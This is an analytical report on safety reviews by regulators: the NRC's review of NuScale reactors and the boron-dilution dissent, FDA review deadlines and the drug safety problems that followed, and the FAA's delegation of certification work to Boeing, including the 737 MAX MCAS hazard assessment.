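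Reanalysis also involves judgement, and it can raise a false alarm. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, went through case records from a large trial of the diabetes drug Avandia and argued that the trial had failed to count some heart problems among patients taking the drug. The FDA restricted Avandia that year, partly because of other studies. Researchers at Duke University later reassessed the trial's cases and got results close to the original ones. In 2013 the FDA moved to lift most of the restrictions.

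### The NuScale review

Each of NuScale's reactors would generate about 50 megawatts of electricity, and up to 12 would sit in one pool of water. Cooling water circulates through the core by convection, without pumps, and the safety systems work without electric power.

NuScale's design certification application ran to more than 12,000 pages, plus 14 reports on single topics, according to a company statement carried by Business Wire. In *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review* (2021), NuScale counted about two million pages that it had made available for review or audit and more than 250,000 hours of review, roughly 150 years of work for one person. The NRC numbered its formal requests for information, and one from May 2018 was No. 484, although NuScale said it had received far fewer than earlier applicants. The NRC finished the review 41 months after docketing the application,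 just inside its 42-month schedule.

The staff and NuScale kept a list of 29 "highly challenging issues". Some arose because NuScale was still completing the design during the review. For example, its tests led to changes in the emergency valves, so staff had to review the new version and redo some of their own calculations.

One of the hardest issues concerned boron, which NuScale dissolves in the cooling water to absorb neutrons and restrain the chain reaction. In some accidents the emergency valves open, water boils in the core, and the steam passes into the steel containment vessel around the reactor, where it condenses and flows back. Most of the boron stays behind when water boils, so after a few hours the core has plenty of it, while the water in the downcomer (the space surrounding the core and the chimney above it) has very little. If something pushed that diluted water into the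 core quickly, the chain reaction could restart.

NuScale had dismissed this possibility in its report on long-term cooling, arguing that nothing could push a large volume of diluted water into the core, so there was "no credible mechanism" for a restart. The NRC's staff disagreed in request No. 484, which NuScale (2019) reproduced with its reply. They described routes by which diluted water could reach the core, said the company's answer to an earlier question had been inadequate, and asked for a calculation of where the boron would go over time. NuScale answered in September 2018, replaced that answer in July 2019 and supplemented the new version in November 2019. It calculated that boron would build up in the core over three days, and found no overall dilution there over seven days. This addressed a gradual loss of boron from the core, but diluted water would still be in the downcomer,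 where something could disturb it.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, began reviewing the downcomer problem in early 2020. NuScale then acknowledged in an internal report that it had made errors in handling the problem. It changed the settings that open the emergency valves and added holes to the riser, the chimney above the core, so that borated water could mix into the downcomer. But the holes stop working once the emergency valves open, because the water level falls below them. The committee told the NRC that it could not reach a final conclusion on the reactor's safety until the problem was resolved, according to the agency's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020).

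NRC staff also found a gap through their own calculations. NuScale had concluded that the holes would stay under water during any small leak until the emergency valves opened. Staff found that the holes would be uncovered sooner if a certain small leak coincided with an unusually cold pool and valves at the unfavourable end of their tolerances. They accepted the design because this combination was so unlikely, and because the reactor would stay shut down if all its control rods went in, although the usual analysis assumes that one sticks.

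Shanlai Lu, an NRC engineer, thought the remaining danger was serious enough to withhold agreement from parts of the staff's safety evaluation. Operators recovering from an accident might inject water using systems that NuScale had left out of its accident analysis. *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation Boron Dilution Events* (Lu, 2020) gives preliminary calculations for operators spraying cold water into the top of the reactor an hour after the emergency valves opened. The spray would condense steam and lower the pressure, and diluted water would replace all the water in the core in less than a minute. Lu expected the resulting surge of power to damage the fuel.

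Lu estimated that such mistakes could cause damage between once in 3 million years and once in 30,000 years of operation. Lu assumed that the emergency valves open at least once in 1,000 years, then multiplied that rate by a third, because the water contains enough boron for such a severe dilution during only a third of the fuel cycle, and by a chance of operator error between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Those inputs give a range from once in 3 million years (0.001 × 0.33 × 0.001) to once in 300,000 years. To reach Lu's upper figure of once in 30,000 years, the valves would have to open about once a century. That may be right, since once in 1,000 years was a minimum, but Lu's dissent did not give the higher rate.

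The NRC supervisor who answered Lu agreed that NuScale had recognised the problem late, but rejected Lu's conclusion. Starting the injection systems takes several deliberate steps, so using them at the wrong moment would be an operator error. The analysis of design basis accidents does not have to include errors of that kind. Staff had considered such errors when they reviewed the risk assessment, with help from an independent study by the NRC's research office. The study found that one kind of injection could cause a violent surge, but only after a pipe break in which the control rods failed to go in, the emergency valves failed to open on demand, and operators later injected water unusually fast. Even partly inserted rods would probably prevent the surge.

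Lu, by contrast, expected a surge with every rod in place. Much of the dispute was about how well water mixes inside the reactor, which both sides judged from experiments in other equipment. Lu proposed adding a passive system to supply boron. The supervisor replied that the reactor did not need one, and that it was not the NRC's job to choose a design change for an applicant.

The advisory committee took a position between the two. In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020), dated 29 July, it found reasonable assurance of safety and recommended approval. But it wanted a stronger technical basis for the recovery procedures, and it disagreed with the staff's view that the risk assessment did not need updating to include boron dilution. A future company applying to build and run a plant would have to do both tasks. The staff issued their final safety evaluation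 on 28 August. In October, committee member March-Leuba (2020), in *Boron Dilution Events in the NuScale Power Module*, listed three recovery scenarios that, to his knowledge, nobody had fully analysed. He urged the NRC not to license a plant until that analysis was done.

The NRC had met its schedule partly by postponing some issues. Besides the boron work, its staff proposed to exclude three parts of the design from the certification: shielding in a wall, possible leakage from a gas monitoring system, and the durability of the steam generator tubes. NuScale considered the gas monitoring exclusion unnecessary but called it the only viable way to finish on time. Deferral is reasonable when the missing information depends on a plant that has not been fully designed, and certification alone does not allow anyone to operate a reactor. But it leaves the problem to a customer who has already chosen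 the design, when changing it costs more.

NuScale dealt with the boron problem in its next design, the US460, which raised each reactor's output to 77 megawatts. It put holes in the riser at several heights and added baskets in the containment vessel holding boron that dissolves into the returning water. The NRC's staff checked the company's mixing calculations with their own fluid dynamics models. The calculated margin against a restart was small, though NuScale's assumptions were pessimistic. In its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale US460 Small Modular Reactor* (2025), the advisory committee considered the matter resolved.

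According to the American Public Power Association, the NRC approved the US460 in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application, ahead of schedule and under budget. POWER Magazine explained that the NRC issued a standard design approval, which leaves more open to later challenge than a certification does.

The boron baskets are a passive boron system of the general kind Lu had proposed five years earlier. This suggests that Lu's proposal was practical and that the questions of 2018 and 2020 were worth the time they took. It does not prove that the first design was unsafe, since the new one runs at higher power and NuScale may have wanted more margin for other reasons.

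### How reviewers put a disagreement on record

Lu used the non-concurrence process, in which an NRC employee declines to endorse a document while the agency is still deciding. An employee can challenge a position the agency has already taken by filing a differing professional opinion. These two processes make up the NRC's Differing Views Program. Employees can also take a safety concern to the agency's inspector general or to Congress, where the FDA scientist David Graham testified about Vioxx.

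NRC staff use the Differing Views Program about ten times a year or less, out of thousands of decisions. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) describes a March overhaul that set much shorter time targets.

| Procedure | Before, in business days | New target, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-concurrence | 59 | 11 to 15 |
| Differing professional opinion | 135, a goal the NRC did not always meet | 11 to 21 |

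Under the new procedure, staff rank each dissent by its importance to safety and check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue. The people assigned to a dissent work on nothing else until they finish, instead of fitting it around their normal duties as before. In two trials, the process took an average of 7.5 business days. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, argued that many disputes that were "not all that safety significant" had dragged on. Congress had already told the agency to keep any delay in proportion to the safety issue, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had recommended faster handling and ways to settle disputes without escalating them.

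Assigning people full time is a clear improvement, because a dissent does no good while it sits in a queue for months. Ranking the dissents is riskier, because Lu and the supervisor disagreed about how important the boron problem was, and anyone who relied on the official risk estimate would probably have ranked Lu's dissent low. Whoever does the ranking should therefore take the dissenter's estimate seriously until somebody has checked it.

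Applicants also want a way to object. NuScale complained that it often had little choice but to accept a staff position it thought wrong, because arguing would delay the review and raise its cost. It proposed letting companies appeal to a neutral decision-maker, whose ruling the staff could override only by notifying the commissioners. The NRC declined, saying that companies could already take disputes to senior managers or the commissioners, and that formal appeals would take more time. But the existing routes are slow, so a company short of time is unlikely to use them. Deadline pressure can therefore make applicants, as well as reviewers, drop valid points.

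### The case for faster reviews

The NRC charges applicants for the hours its staff spend on them. The American nuclear industry's trade association reported that NuScale had incurred $29 million in costs after 14 months of review, on top of $12 million in pre-application fees, and expected the review to cost $55 million to $65 million in total (NEI, 2018). NuScale put its whole cost, including preparing the application, at more than half a billion dollars. Few new companies can raise that much before they are allowed to sell anything.

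Delay can also harm safety, as the trade association argued. If a new reactor is safer than existing plants, each year of review is a year in which it can't replace them. The same is true of reactors that would replace coal plants, whose smoke kills people every year. A predictable schedule also helps investors, who can plan for a two-year review but may not invest at all if told it could take two years or five. The industry has asked for reviews that take less than two years and cost less than $10 million.

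A long review is not necessarily thorough, either. The NRC found that it had divided NuScale's application among specialist branches, whose reviewers did not always know how much their part mattered to the reactor's overall risk, and that some spent more effort than the risk justified. NuScale complained that it had to analyse events far rarer than one in a million per year, some of which would not have damaged the core. With a deadline, managers at least have to decide which questions matter most.

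In the 1980s the FDA often took more than two years to approve a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge sponsors fees and hire more reviewers, in return for commitments to decide most applications by a set date. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper limit for years lost was about 56,000, which assumes the act caused all the harm from drugs submitted under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

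Whether a longer review is worthwhile depends heavily on the drug. Suppose a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and six more months of review would have a 2% chance of exposing a hidden danger that would otherwise kill 5,000 people. The delay would lead to 500 deaths and prevent 100 on average. If an equally good treatment were already on sale, the delay would lead to almost no deaths, and preventing the same 100 would justify it. The FDA roughly makes this distinction by aiming to review drugs that promise a major improvement within six months and others within ten. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods start after the 60-day filing check.

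### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The fee law set deadlines for decisions, which the FDA can meet by either approving or refusing a drug, but approvals began to bunch in the weeks before the deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, to see whether the first group had more safety problems after going on sale.

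| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New boxed warning, the FDA's strongest | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. The interval is very wide because the FDA and manufacturers withdraw few drugs, so reclassifying a handful could change the result considerably. The third problem is also weak evidence about safety, since a company may drop a tablet or a dose because it sells badly.

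FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and the conclusion did not hold. Carpenter and colleagues published a correction but stood by their main finding. The table gives the original figures, which are not precise estimates of a deadline's effect.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and different co-authors again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing and colleagues examined 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Products approved close to their deadlines had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other products. Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others.

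That last result makes it hard to blame speed alone. Reviewers probably finish easy applications early and use all the available time on difficult ones, so drugs approved near a deadline may already have been riskier. But Carpenter and colleagues' comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, whose applications should have been even more difficult. The evidence therefore fits a modest harm from last-minute decisions better than a general harm from fast reviews. None of these studies assigned deadlines at random, so they cannot show how much of the difference the deadline caused.

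A deadline's effect also depends on staffing. The 1992 law paired its deadlines with money for reviewers, which is largely why it could shorten reviews without simply cutting the work. In April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services began eliminating about 3,500 FDA jobs. It promised to spare drug reviewers, but they depend on colleagues who schedule meetings, manage documents and inspect factories. If those colleagues leave and the deadlines stay, reviewers have less time to reanalyse data.

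### New deadlines and borrowed reviews at the NRC

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to adopt fixed deadlines of at most 18 months for a final decision on building and operating a new reactor and one year for a decision on keeping an existing one running. The NRC may exceed a deadline only when the applicant is at fault. To enforce the deadlines, the order called for caps on the hourly fees the agency can recover.

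The agency must fund any hours beyond a cap, which gives managers a reason to drop trivial questions. They have the same reason to drop an important question that is slow to resolve, such as the NuScale boron exchange, which took 18 months from the formal request to the last written answer. The exception for applicants could help, provided the NRC uses it when a company submits an unfinished design. TerraPower's 18-month review shows that staff can work at this pace on a new type of reactor after long preparation, but that review covered only permission to build. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) proposes reducing or abolishing application fees and funding the NRC from general taxation. This would relieve applicants of the cost without tying the agency's income to the length of each review.

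The order also called for a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already tested. The NRC completed the rule creating that route on 22 October 2026 (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). According to the NRC, an applicant that cites an earlier authorisation as evidence that its safety features work must identify how the authorisation satisfies each relevant requirement, and address any change in the design, its hazards, the site or the assumptions behind the safety analysis.

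There is a good argument for this, since a test on a real reactor can be better evidence than a calculation, and a second agency gains little by repeating work that the first did well. But a demonstration reactor may run briefly on a remote government site, while a commercial one may run for decades near a town. The order tells the NRC to review only the risks that come with the new use, not those the other department has already addressed, so reviewers will have to establish what that department examined. If NuScale had come to the NRC by this route with its original claim that boron dilution was not credible, reviewers would have needed to know whether anyone had tested the claim or merely accepted it.

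## How the FAA hands review work to a manufacturer's own employees

Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA lets a manufacturer's own employees decide, on the agency's behalf, whether much of a new aircraft meets the rules. The manufacturer pays and manages these employees. This goes further than an NRC reviewer's reliance on an earlier authorisation, which comes from another part of the government. Boeing has held an ODA since 2009.

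### Why the FAA delegates

Certifying an airliner requires a very large number of findings, which are decisions that a part or system complies with a particular rule. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's audit *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) counted about 700 FAA engineers and 250 inspectors responsible for more than 1,600 manufacturers. Boeing alone had about 1,500 employees authorised to act for the FAA. Replacing each of them with a government employee would have more than doubled that FAA workforce, though fewer might have been enough because many of the Boeing employees also had other duties.

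The FAA is also short of specialists, because the people who know a new design best usually work for the manufacturer. It has delegated work to whole organisations since 1956. By 2015, one manufacturer was approving about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft. The FAA told the auditors that without ODA, American aircraft production and repair would be "unacceptably delayed". It says it aims to delegate findings on familiar, low-risk designs so its own engineers can concentrate on safety-critical or new ones.

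### How a company employee comes to make the finding

The company proposes in a certification plan how it will show compliance, and the FAA then decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate. It can change this division during the project. For a new seat, for example, the company's engineers show in a test that the seat withstands the required force, then write a report. If the FAA has kept the finding, one of its engineers reads the report and decides whether the seat complies. If the FAA has delegated it, an employee in the company's ODA unit decides, and the FAA may never see the report unless it audits that employee's work. By law, these employees must act independently of the company when they make a finding.

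Under the older system, the FAA appointed designated engineering representatives individually. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw their work. Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA created in 2005 and fully introduced in 2009, made the company responsible for choosing and supervising delegates. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing managers and advisers then stood between the delegates and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the agency.

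An engineer who had worked at Boeing under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that the earlier designees expected to lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed. Even under the older system, though, the FAA had trouble removing bad designees. In one case, it began to doubt a designee's work in 1997 and took more than three years to end the appointment.

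### What the FAA has to know before it delegates

The FAA can keep risky findings for its own review only if it recognises them. It decides early which ones are risky and relies heavily on the company's description of the design, so a new function can look routine if the company presents it as a small addition to an old one. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. It also delegated the review of safety documents for MCAS that it had at first kept.

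Those counts weight trivial and vital tasks equally, so they do not prove that the FAA delegated too much. The staffing figures are more worrying. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review from its own specialists, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The resulting report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), stated that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 employees for the 1,500 delegates. Only 24 of them were engineers, six of them senior. The reviewers warned that these engineers may have been too little involved in the 737 MAX to judge whether it complied. If so, delegation had reduced the knowledge the FAA needed to delegate well.

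The FAA also had limited means of discovering whether delegates were doing good work. The DOT Office of Inspector General examined its oversight of six companies in 2015:

| What the auditors looked at | What they found |
|---|---|
| 123 problems the FAA had identified in audits of five companies | About half were minor, such as paperwork errors |
| 411 delegates based at suppliers | The FAA had reviewed 16 of them (4%) in a year |
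| One inspector responsible for nearly 400 delegates | The inspector had reviewed 9; a sound sample would have been almost 60 |
| 159 FAA engineers and inspectors | 70 had not completed the minimum number of inspections |

The last figure partly reflects confusion among FAA teams about what the minimum was. In one audit, the FAA found informal notes that a company should have removed from a project folder, and the FAA and the company took more than a year to settle the matter. The delegates may still have been making good decisions, but the FAA would have had trouble detecting bad ones. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the FAA still had not adopted a way to direct its oversight to the greatest risks.

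### Pressure on the delegates

In November 2016, while the 737 MAX was going through certification, Boeing surveyed its delegates about undue pressure, meaning attempts to influence the decisions they made on the FAA's behalf. Of the respondents, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee's staff described the 39% once as having experienced undue pressure and elsewhere as having perceived potential pressure, so the figure is not a count of proven interference. It is still a high proportion for people whose job depends on being independent. Two former leaders of the 737 MAX programme told the committee that they knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

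A delegate can lose independence without being threatened. The inspector general's 2021 audit found that Boeing engineers sometimes approved designs for the FAA that they had worked on themselves, World of Aviation reported. Someone who has spent months on a design is badly placed to see its flaws. The House committee also found that delegates had sometimes raised doubts inside Boeing, but colleagues explained them away and nobody told the FAA because no rule required it. Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two FAA cases that included allegations of undue pressure, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

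In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 54% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said the agency did not delegate appropriately, and 56% thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, and the 737 MAX was grounded at the time, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented. Among all respondents, however, 71% said their immediate manager supported safety.

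### When FAA managers overruled their own engineers

The FAA's specialists may not decide a finding even when the agency keeps it in-house. In rare engine failures, fragments burst through the engine's casing. In 1989 fragments from a DC-10's tail engine cut the hydraulic lines to its control surfaces, and 112 people died in the crash landing. FAA rules require designers to minimise the danger from such fragments. When the agency examined the previous generation of the 737 in 1997, it warned Boeing that new engines would require a new review of how well the design protected the flight controls, including the cable that moves the rudder.

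In 2016 the FAA offered Boeing a way to show that the 737 MAX, which had new engines, complied with regulations without a change to the rudder cable's design. At least six of the agency's specialists refused to agree. A safety review board called in a panel of FAA engineers and managers, which concluded in January 2017 that the proposal fell short of the minimum the regulations required, and the board agreed. The responsible manager replied that the FAA had followed all its rules and procedures, and closed the matter. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended otherwise, and said that managers had overruled them without a persuasive technical answer.

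Neither 737 MAX crash involved the rudder cable, and the managers may have been right that the risk was acceptable. But outsiders can't judge that decision from a statement that the agency followed its procedures. The NRC supervisor who rejected Lu's dissent about the NuScale reactor, by contrast, answered the engineering argument in a reply that outsiders can assess.

The other dispute concerned the Boeing 787, whose largely carbon-fibre structure conducts electricity poorly. Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing to spread lightning current and help keep it from igniting the fuel inside. In late 2018 the company decided the foil was unnecessary, and it built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. In June an FAA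 employee objected in a memo that managers were delegating the related safety assessment to Boeing because the agency could not keep up with the delivery schedule.

Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that a manufacturer may build what it likes at its own financial risk but cannot deliver anything the FAA has not approved. Boeing delivered none of the altered aircraft before the approval. However, it had already finished 40 sets of wings, which made a refusal much more expensive, and one FAA official suspected that Boeing intended this.

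An earlier dispute over the 787 had a worse outcome. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. FAA managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's ODA unit, which concluded that the batteries met the FAA's conditions without the container. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s produced fire or smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet. It then required a steel container vented to the outside.

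Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the 737 MAX complied with the regulations. In the rudder and lightning cases, though, FAA specialists had seen the problem and objected. Delegating less would not have changed either result, because no manager had to answer the specialists' engineering objections.

### The case for delegation

U.S. airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, a period in which manufacturers approved most of their own certification work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said the FAA's certification process played a major part in producing airliners that, over five years, had one fatal crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. It said the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is sufficiently involved. Its recommendations did not address whether ODA was desirable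 in general, but some aimed to make the process less bureaucratic so that people could communicate.

The accident record is good evidence that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation causes the safety, because pilot training, engines and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Most of the improvement in safety also came before ODA, when the FAA chose and supervised individual designees, so the record supports delegation more strongly than it supports letting the company manage the delegates.

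Europe divides the work between company and regulator differently. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves a manufacturer's whole design organisation, which must have its own engineers independently check each demonstration of compliance. The company then declares that its design complies. EASA chooses which demonstrations to examine itself, based on how new or complex a feature is, how serious its failure would be and how well the company has performed. It can accept the others without checking them. The company can also approve minor design changes itself.

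| | Individual designees | ODA as created in 2005 | European design organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | FAA | Company | Company |
| Who supervises the checker's work | FAA contact | Company, with FAA audits | Company, with EASA audits |
| For whom the checker acts | FAA | FAA | Company |

The European arrangement makes responsibility clearer because no employee has to represent both the regulator and the company. But the company still pays the people who check its work, and EASA still has to understand a feature well enough to know whether to examine it more closely.

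### What changed after the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act restored part of the older system by requiring the FAA to approve each new member of an ODA unit and to assign its own specialists to advise the unit's members. Neither the company nor the FAA may stop a delegate from talking to FAA staff. The act also made it illegal for a company's supervisors to interfere with delegates and allowed larger penalties for undue pressure.

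Other provisions require manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can operate flight controls without a pilot's command. Except in routine matters, the FAA may not delegate findings on features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic until it has checked the company's assumptions about how people will behave. This requirement still depends on someone classifying the feature as critical.

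The act also ordered an outside review of companies that hold an ODA for large airliners, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel's 2024 report for the FAA, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents, seven surveys and over 250 interviews. One of its 27 findings was a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Some employees, including delegates, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

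Boeing had moved the management of its ODA unit away from its design engineers in 2021 and appointed an ombudsperson for delegates in 2022. The panel found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference. But Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings it used to decide whom to furlough first. A delegate who held up an expensive project could therefore be punished months later, with little way to prove the connection.

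### Boeing's authorization in 2025 and 2026

In May 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years, instead of the five Boeing had requested, to make sure the company made required improvements. The FAA granted another three years from June 2025 after seeing "improvements in most areas", according to Air Freight News.

The FAA had separately taken back the power to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that each finished aircraft is safe to fly. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the second time because of production problems. In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks, which let the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own. The FAA (2026) reported similar findings from both over eight months, and on 20 July it let Boeing issue all the certificates again. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford said inspectors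 would now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

Comparing the two sets of inspections was a sensible test, and a regulator could use it for other delegated work. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own, and both sets of inspectors could have missed the same defects. The test also covered only the inspection of finished aircraft. Before the authorization expires in 2028, the FAA will have to judge whether Boeing's delegates would now stand up to their employer over a doubtful hazard analysis, which is harder to measure.

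## How the 737 MAX hazard assessment passed review

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS, the software that could lower the 737 MAX's nose, as a "major" failure, two ranks below catastrophic. Less than two years after the aircraft entered service, false activations had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing's engineers, test pilots and delegates took part in the assessment, along with several FAA offices, but hardly anyone saw all of it.

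### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. In tight turns and near a stall (when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift), the engines made the control column feel lighter than FAA rules allow, so a pilot could have pulled the nose up too easily. In its summary of the later safety review, the FAA (2020) explained that airliners do not normally fly in these conditions, but that the 737 MAX would not have met the regulations without the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

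MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally use the stabilizer to trim the aircraft, adjusting it until they can hold their course without pushing or pulling on the column. The column moves the elevators, hinged panels at the back of the stabilizer. If the stabilizer is far enough out of position, it can overpower the elevators, and then the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the column alone.

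Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns. That version moved the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, according to AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development*. Boeing already had a system of the same name on a military tanker based on the 767, which is partly why its engineers did not consider MCAS new or novel.

The tanker's version of MCAS compared readings from the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, while the 737 MAX's version relied on one sensor. Everett Herald's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system* reports that when asked about this after the second crash, Boeing replied that the two systems had little in common besides the acronym. If so, the tanker was poor evidence that MCAS was familiar. An FAA engineer who had compared the two designs would have noticed the missing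 cross-check, but the FAA had no clear criteria for which features Boeing had to present to its specialists. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that other countries' authorities publish such criteria, and that novelty is usually one of them.

### Why a false activation was only "major"

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing chose the severity class. Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS wrongly moved the stabilizer as far as it could. It concluded that pilots would notice the trim wheel turning, the nose dropping or the control column getting heavier, and that they could hold the nose up with the column, then trim away the force with switches on the control wheel. If the stabilizer kept moving, Boeing expected them to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer and cut off power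 to its motor. Boeing assumed that they would act immediately and would not need exceptional skill or strength.

That conclusion strongly affected the design, because the FAA may accept a single sensor where a false reading would be a major failure, but not where it would be catastrophic. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), an article on the specialist aviation blog Satcom Guru, argues that even a rating of hazardous, the category between major and catastrophic, would have led Boeing to use a second processor already built into the flight control computer.

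Boeing classed a false activation in unusual flight conditions as hazardous, for which the target is about one in 10 million per flight hour. But it assumed a one-in-1,000 chance of an aircraft being in those conditions, and multiplied that by the chance of the failure. A failure rate of one in 10,000 per hour would then meet the target (0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001), even though it is ten times the limit for a major failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation. The multiplication also assumes that the failure doesn't push the aircraft into unusual conditions, which a strong nose-down command might do.

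FAA guidance called for test pilots to wait before correcting a malfunction, often one second to recognise it and three to react. Manufacturers had come to treat those four seconds as the time an airline pilot would need. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so on that assumption the stabilizer would move only about one degree before the pilot responded. Boeing also had to show that pilots could control an aircraft that was already out of trim, and for that test it used the slower rate of the pilots' electric trim.

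| Case | Rate (degrees per second) | Time (seconds) | Stabilizer movement (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's out-of-trim test | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| The same test at the MCAS rate | 0.27 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Assumed pilot response to MCAS | 0.27 | 4 | 1.1 |
| One full activation of the final MCAS | 0.27 | About 9 | 2.5 |

A reviewer needed to ask for evidence that ordinary airline crews who were not expecting a malfunction would respond correctly in four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the FAA's figures. It cited a NASA experiment in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. The three-second figure went back at least to 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. But the figures came from FAA guidance, which required a company to justify its recognition time only if it was shorter than one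 second. Because Boeing had met the published criterion, neither Boeing nor the FAA had to defend it.

The FAA was also in a poor position to object. It received only a summary of the functional hazard assessment, and the details and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. The summary arrived when the FAA was about to authorise its official flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this much too late to influence the design. In its stabilizer analysis, Boeing concluded that the aircraft could fly and land safely after any single failure, "without requiring exceptional pilot skill or strength", but the hazard findings needed to check this are blank in the copy that the FAA (2022) released to the public.

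### The alarms that Boeing left out of the simulator

Boeing tested its assumption by putting pilots in a simulator and moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to test how pilots responded to a false activation whatever the cause, so it did not simulate the causes.

However, what the pilots experience depends on why the stabilizer is moving. A false angle-of-attack reading could also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and could make the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. Each has its own warning or checklist, so the crew would have several problems to sort out while the stabilizer was moving. Some of the warnings would suggest that the aircraft was flying too slowly and needed its nose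 lowered. "That's the actual scenario that never got evaluated in the simulator," the safety board's Dana Schulze said, as quoted by the Daily Herald.

The omission followed from how the FAA reviews a new version of an old aircraft. The company has to assess what it changed and anything the change affects. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rule did not cover them, even though they affected MCAS. Boeing also reused parts of the older aircraft's safety analysis without enough evaluation, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, and never assessed MCAS as one complete function.

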